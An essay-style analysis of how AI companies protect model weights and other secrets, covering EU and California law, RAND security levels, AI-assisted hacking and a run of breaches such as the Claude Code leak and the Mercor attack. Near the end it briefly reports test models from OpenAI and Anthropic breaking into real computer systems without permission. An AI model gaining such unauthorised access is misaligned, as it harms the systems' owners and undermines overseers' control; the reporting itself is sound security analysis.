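The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe the Code's cybersecurity requirements as extensive. Developers who sign it must encrypt unreleased weights, keep a register of every place they are stored, screen staff who have access to them and arrange independent security reviews.

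The Code lets each company name the attackers it intends to stop, provided they include insiders and non-state outside groups. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, though the Act still applies to it. Since August the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments have the technical staff to supervise the Act properly. A regulator without expertise would have to rely on a company's own account of its security.

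California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train very large models and have annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no minimum security standard, so a company with modest security can comply if it describes its protections accurately and maintains them.

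Its reporting rule requires a developer to tell the state about stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. A developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model by a rival that used it purely for business.

Lohn calls the demands in SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act generic, and wants specific federal rules for companies that can afford them. If Congress will not act, he suggests copying the security directives the government already imposes on pipelines and railways. His case is persuasive for the basic measures in SL1 to SL3, on which experts mostly agree. SL5 would be harder to write into law while its designers are unsure whether parts of it will work.

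### Whether SL5 is possible, and at what price

RAND's experts disagreed fundamentally about the top security levels. Some believed that SL3 would stop every class of attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. If either group is right, SL5 wastes a great deal of money.

RAND takes a position between them. It says that nobody can currently protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers, but that isolation and years of development could plausibly protect one kept in-house. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, since even well-protected American intelligence agencies have lost secrets. Their losses also show that isolation lowers the risk without removing it.

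The main drawback of strict security is slower research. Suppose that it slows a laboratory's research by 10 per cent, or 1.2 months a year, and that losing its weights would erase a six-month lead. The security is worth the delay to the laboratory if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points, because a fifth of six months is also 1.2 months. These numbers are invented, and no expert can supply the real ones. The calculation also leaves out public harm, such as criminals using a stolen model, which might justify strict security even when the laboratory itself would be worse off.

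Strict isolation could also slow work that makes AI safer. RAND acknowledges that popular tools for studying what happens inside a model need full access to the weights and would break its SL3 rules. Outside academics would find it even harder to get access.

Foreign staff would bear some of the burden of tighter security if companies began to vet by nationality. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 about 38 per cent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Companies that excluded Chinese citizens would lose many of these researchers and send some of them to Chinese competitors. They would also miss many thieves, since Dejan Karabasevic, who sold American Superconductor's code, was Serbian, and Walter Liew was an American citizen. Federal law generally forbids employers to discriminate by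 national origin, with limited exceptions for national security.

Nationality has some relevance because Beijing can pressure a researcher whose parents live in China. But an employer can address that risk by asking staff about foreign contacts and offering help to anyone under pressure. This works better when staff don't fear that an honest answer will end their careers. Lohn, who takes Chinese theft seriously, still recommends admitting more foreign students and making the United States more welcoming to them.

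### When the attacker is an AI

RAND classifies attackers on the assumption that skill is expensive, and AI is weakening that assumption. According to Lohn, in 2025 the company XBow topped a leaderboard for bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws in their software. XBow's AI had found more flaws than any human competitor.

Attackers have also used AI in real break-ins. Lohn described a Chinese attacker who linked about twenty AI models, each for a different task, and used them against a series of victims. The techniques were old and unsophisticated, but the AI could try many of them.

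Neither example shows that an AI could steal a frontier model. Finding a flaw is only one step in such a theft, and the thief would still have to copy out a terabyte of weights before anyone noticed. Lohn called the danger that AI would greatly strengthen Chinese hacking "more hypothetical than realized" so far.

Even so, the lower levels of the scale may be going out of date. If a small gang can rent expertise that once required a large team, a company that built its defences against the gangs of 2024 is less secure than its SL3 rating suggests. The experts agreed most about digital break-ins, which are also the attacks AI is most likely to make cheaper. The cost of bribery, physical entry and tampering with equipment should change much less.

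Lohn argues that security teams rely on many imperfect layers because a human attacker runs out of time or patience before finding a way through all of them, whereas an AI can keep probing until it learns where the holes are. This more basic problem is a serious objection to setting requirements by the number of layers, as RAND does when it asks for four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It applies less to barriers that do not rely on the attacker giving up, such as a network with no outside connection or a hardware cap on how fast data can leave.

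Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, and a frontier developer can use its models before anyone else. In April, Lohn thought it unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more, and estimated that Chinese models were about six months behind the leading American ones. If that gap holds, American defenders have about six months to use a new model to find and repair flaws before Chinese operators have a comparable one.

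## Known breaches at AI companies

No theft of a frontier model's weights is publicly known. Outsiders have obtained staff discussions, source code and contractors' files, which companies guard less closely than weights. Linwei Ding's theft from Google has a well-documented link to China, but the incidents below do not.

### Model weights

As of December 2025, there were no confirmed, publicly documented cases of theft of AI model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. None appears to have become public since.

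That statement is safest if limited to frontier models. In October 2022 an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and images, and the company's image models soon circulated online. The loss was modest because NovelAI had built them on a model anyone could already download.

Weights have also leaked without a break-in. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama models, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked the weights of an older model from Mistral, a French developer. Neither leak is known to have involved a Chinese thief, but Chinese developers could download the files like everyone else.

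### Staff discussions at OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. But OpenAI was about to release GPT-4, and a competitor might have learned a good deal from those discussions.

OpenAI executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 that a hacker had stolen company secrets. The public found out 15 months later from a New York Times article based on two anonymous sources, which The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The executives had not disclosed the theft publicly because the hacker took no information about customers or partners. They also thought the hacker was a private person and knew of nothing that connected him to another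 country's government, so they saw no threat to national security and did not tell the FBI.

OpenAI may have been right that the hacker was a private individual, and nobody has shown a link to China. But it reached that view without asking the government, which was best placed to check it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that AI developers lack the government's access to classified intelligence about hackers. A private individual can also sell what he steals.

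After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, wrote to OpenAI's board arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. Aschenbrenner said the company had accused him of leaking other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. Outsiders can't determine why he was dismissed, and the reason would not show whether he was right about security. By the time the story came out, OpenAI had appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board.

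#### The hidden recorder

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a conference-room television. It told the FBI and put a camera in the room. The camera filmed one of its engineers checking behind the television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Agents arrested him on 9 October, and the case became public on 13 October.

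Prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. He is a Saudi citizen, and prosecutors cited his "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia" when they asked a judge to keep him in custody, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. The criminal complaint did not explain what he meant to do with the recordings. Nothing made public connects him to China, which is a reason not to assume that everyone who spies on an American AI company works for Beijing.

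OpenAI deserves some credit for the faster disclosure, but criminal complaints are normally public, so it could hardly have kept the matter quiet for 15 months once it had called the FBI and agents had made an arrest. This gives companies that want to avoid publicity a reason not to call the FBI.

### The Claude Code leak

The code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is a "harness" that gives the Claude model instructions, connects it to other software and limits what it may do. On 30 March 2026 Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of the tool on npm, a public library from which programmers download software.

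Companies usually scramble such code before they publish it, but this release also contained a source map, a file that programmers use to trace faults in the scrambled version back to the original. Anyone who opened the file could recover the original code. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, noticed it on 31 March and announced it on X, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). The file gave access to about 1,900 files and more than 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic withdrew the release, but people had already copied the code more than 40,000 times, as *Inside Claude Code* reports.

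Anthropic attributed the leak to "human error, not a security breach", in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026). That describes the cause fairly, but a competitor could study the code regardless of how it got out. The leak exposed no model weights and, according to Anthropic, no sensitive customer data, but it did expose how the harness works, which a competitor could use to improve its own product.

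It also weakened some of Anthropic's defences against distillation. Libon and colleagues note that the code contained two of them: the fake tool descriptions and a feature that summarised what Claude wrote between tool uses. A distiller who knows about the fake tools can delete them from its recordings before training.

The leak followed similar lapses at Anthropic. Days earlier, the company had left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of its unreleased Mythos model, and in February 2025 an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, quotes Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, who thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this. If Anthropic was right, the safeguards were in place but failed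 to stop the leak, which is about as worrying.

Nobody has shown that a Chinese company used the code, though any could have downloaded it. Under American law, using a trade secret can be misappropriation if the user knows it was disclosed by mistake. But with tens of thousands of copies in circulation, Anthropic would struggle to persuade a court that the code was still secret.

### Contractors and training data

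In June 2025 *Business Insider* found that Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers of training data to AI developers, had carelessly left confidential training documents for Google, Meta and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open. No thief is known to have found the files before the journalists did. Scale responded by switching off public sharing.

Three months later Scale sued Mercor, a smaller rival. Scale alleged that a former executive had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents, including strategies for a large customer, and shared them with Mercor when he moved there, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025). In August xAI had sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files before he took a job at OpenAI. These are allegations, but the new employer in both suits was American, so AI companies evidently worry about losing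 secrets to American competitors as well as Chinese ones.

#### The attack on Mercor

In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services, to collect login credentials. The code was removed within hours of its discovery, but it could spread widely because developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to help train AI models, said it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

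Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to contain internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. According to unconfirmed reports, the hackers also took customers' datasets and details of those customers' secret projects. If so, the instructions and marking guides might be the most useful to a competitor.

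The breach also exposed the contractors' personal data, including biometrics and screenshots of their computers, and by late April they had filed at least seven class-action lawsuits over it, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026).

Mercor's customers responded to the breach in different ways. Meta suspended all its work with the company indefinitely, according to a WIRED article that AI News reposted as *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether its training data had been exposed, and said its users' data was unaffected, according to Benzinga. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic also investigated.

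By July Mercor was telling investors it could raise money at a $20 billion valuation, twice the figure of the previous October. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still customers, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). The talks might have failed, and the valuation might have been higher without the breach. But other contractors deciding how much to spend on security will have noticed that Mercor kept at least three big customers after losing one.

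The attackers seem to have been criminals after money, and no one has shown a link to China. But a gang that fails to collect a ransom may sell the data instead, and a Chinese laboratory could buy it without hacking anyone.

#### Unauthorised use of Mythos

Fortune (2026) reported that information from the Mercor breach also helped outsiders use Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and offered it to about 40 companies in April. On the day of the announcement, a small group that met on a private Discord channel guessed the model's web address and reached it through a contractor's systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

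The group had been using Mythos continuously, though apparently not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the press revealed this later that month. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of harm to its core systems. No link to China has emerged in this case either. The group could send Mythos requests but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off.

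### Which protections would have helped

| Incident | Cause | Who found it | When it happened | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff forum | Intrusion, by a method not made public | Not public | Early 2023 | July 2024, from the press |
| Claude Code | Mistake in packaging a release | An outside researcher | 30 March 2026 | 31 March 2026 |
| Mercor | Malicious code in free software | Not public | March 2026 | By early April 2026 |
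| Mythos Preview | Weak access control at a contractor | Not public | April 2026 | Later that month, from the press |
| OpenAI's conference room | An insider, according to prosecutors | OpenAI | September 2026 | 13 October 2026 |

The protections companies advertise are mostly for weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a campaign that began in early April, days after the Claude Code leak, and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

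Both measures should make weights harder to steal, but neither would have prevented any of the incidents in the table. Claude Code leaked through the channel Anthropic uses to publish software, Mercor's data was on Mercor's own systems, and someone can hide a recorder behind a television without access to a computing cluster.

Cheaper precautions might have protected the companies better. An automatic check could have rejected any release that contained a source map. Requiring a second person's approval would have worked only if that person had looked inside the package. The malicious version of LiteLLM was available so briefly that a company that waited a few days before installing updates would have avoided it, although waiting also delays urgent security fixes. Requiring a login tied to an approved person and computer, as Google's redesigned network does, would have kept out someone who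 had only guessed a web address.

The forum intrusion is harder to judge because the hacker's method is not public. Two-step login might have kept the hacker out, and dividing the discussions among smaller groups would have limited the loss. In the recorder case, OpenAI's staff found the device within days, but the conference room had no camera when somebody installed the recorder.

None of this makes strict protection of weights a waste of money. The lack of a known theft may be partly due to it.

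### Why silence is weak evidence of safety

Copying a model leaves the original in place and the developer's service running, so a theft is noticed only if somebody spots an unusual login or transfer. The evidence may sit unread, as the records of Ding's uploads did at Google. Anthropic had a similar experience with its own models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In response, Anthropic searched its own test records, of which it had generally reviewed only a sample, and found three cases of Claude models getting into real computer systems without permission.

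The known incidents also tend to involve people who wanted attention or money. Shou announced his discovery on X, Lapsus$ advertised what it had stolen, and whoever leaked Meta's weights posted them on a forum. An intelligence service would want to keep a theft secret, and it could run a stolen model on its own computers for years without giving the owner any reason to look for one.

A developer that discovers a theft has some of the same reasons to keep quiet as the manufacturers hacked in 2010, such as fear of shareholder lawsuits. Since December 2023, companies listed on American stock markets have had to disclose a hacking incident within four working days of deciding that it matters to investors. The rule does not cover private companies, and OpenAI was private when it lost the forum discussions. Developers that signed the European Union's Code of Practice must report serious incidents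 to the EU's AI Office, but the public may not hear of them.

The lack of a reported theft may be only weak evidence that a model has not been stolen, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose thieves have copied the weights of 20 models out of 100, the owners notice half of these thefts, and 60 per cent of the noticed thefts become public. The public then hears of six thefts, and 14 stay secret. Of the 94 models with no reported theft, 14 have been stolen, or about 15 per cent. The lack of a report therefore lowers the chance that a given model was stolen only from 20 per cent to 15. If nine in ten of all thefts became public, the chance would fall to about 2 per cent, but nothing in the record of AI companies supports so high a rate of disclosure.

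A lack of public reports is very weak evidence against a theft that the company itself has missed. It is stronger evidence against a theft that many employees know about, since two people told a reporter about the forum intrusion, and the loss of a frontier model's weights would be much harder to keep secret.

Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek probably did not have the weights of the Claude models they queried in their distillation campaigns. With the weights, they could have produced the same answers on their own chips, with the full reasoning included and without the risk of losing accounts. This is some evidence against theft that does not depend on anyone disclosing a breach, but it does not rule out theft by a Chinese intelligence agency, which might not share a stolen model with commercial laboratories for fear of revealing that it had one.
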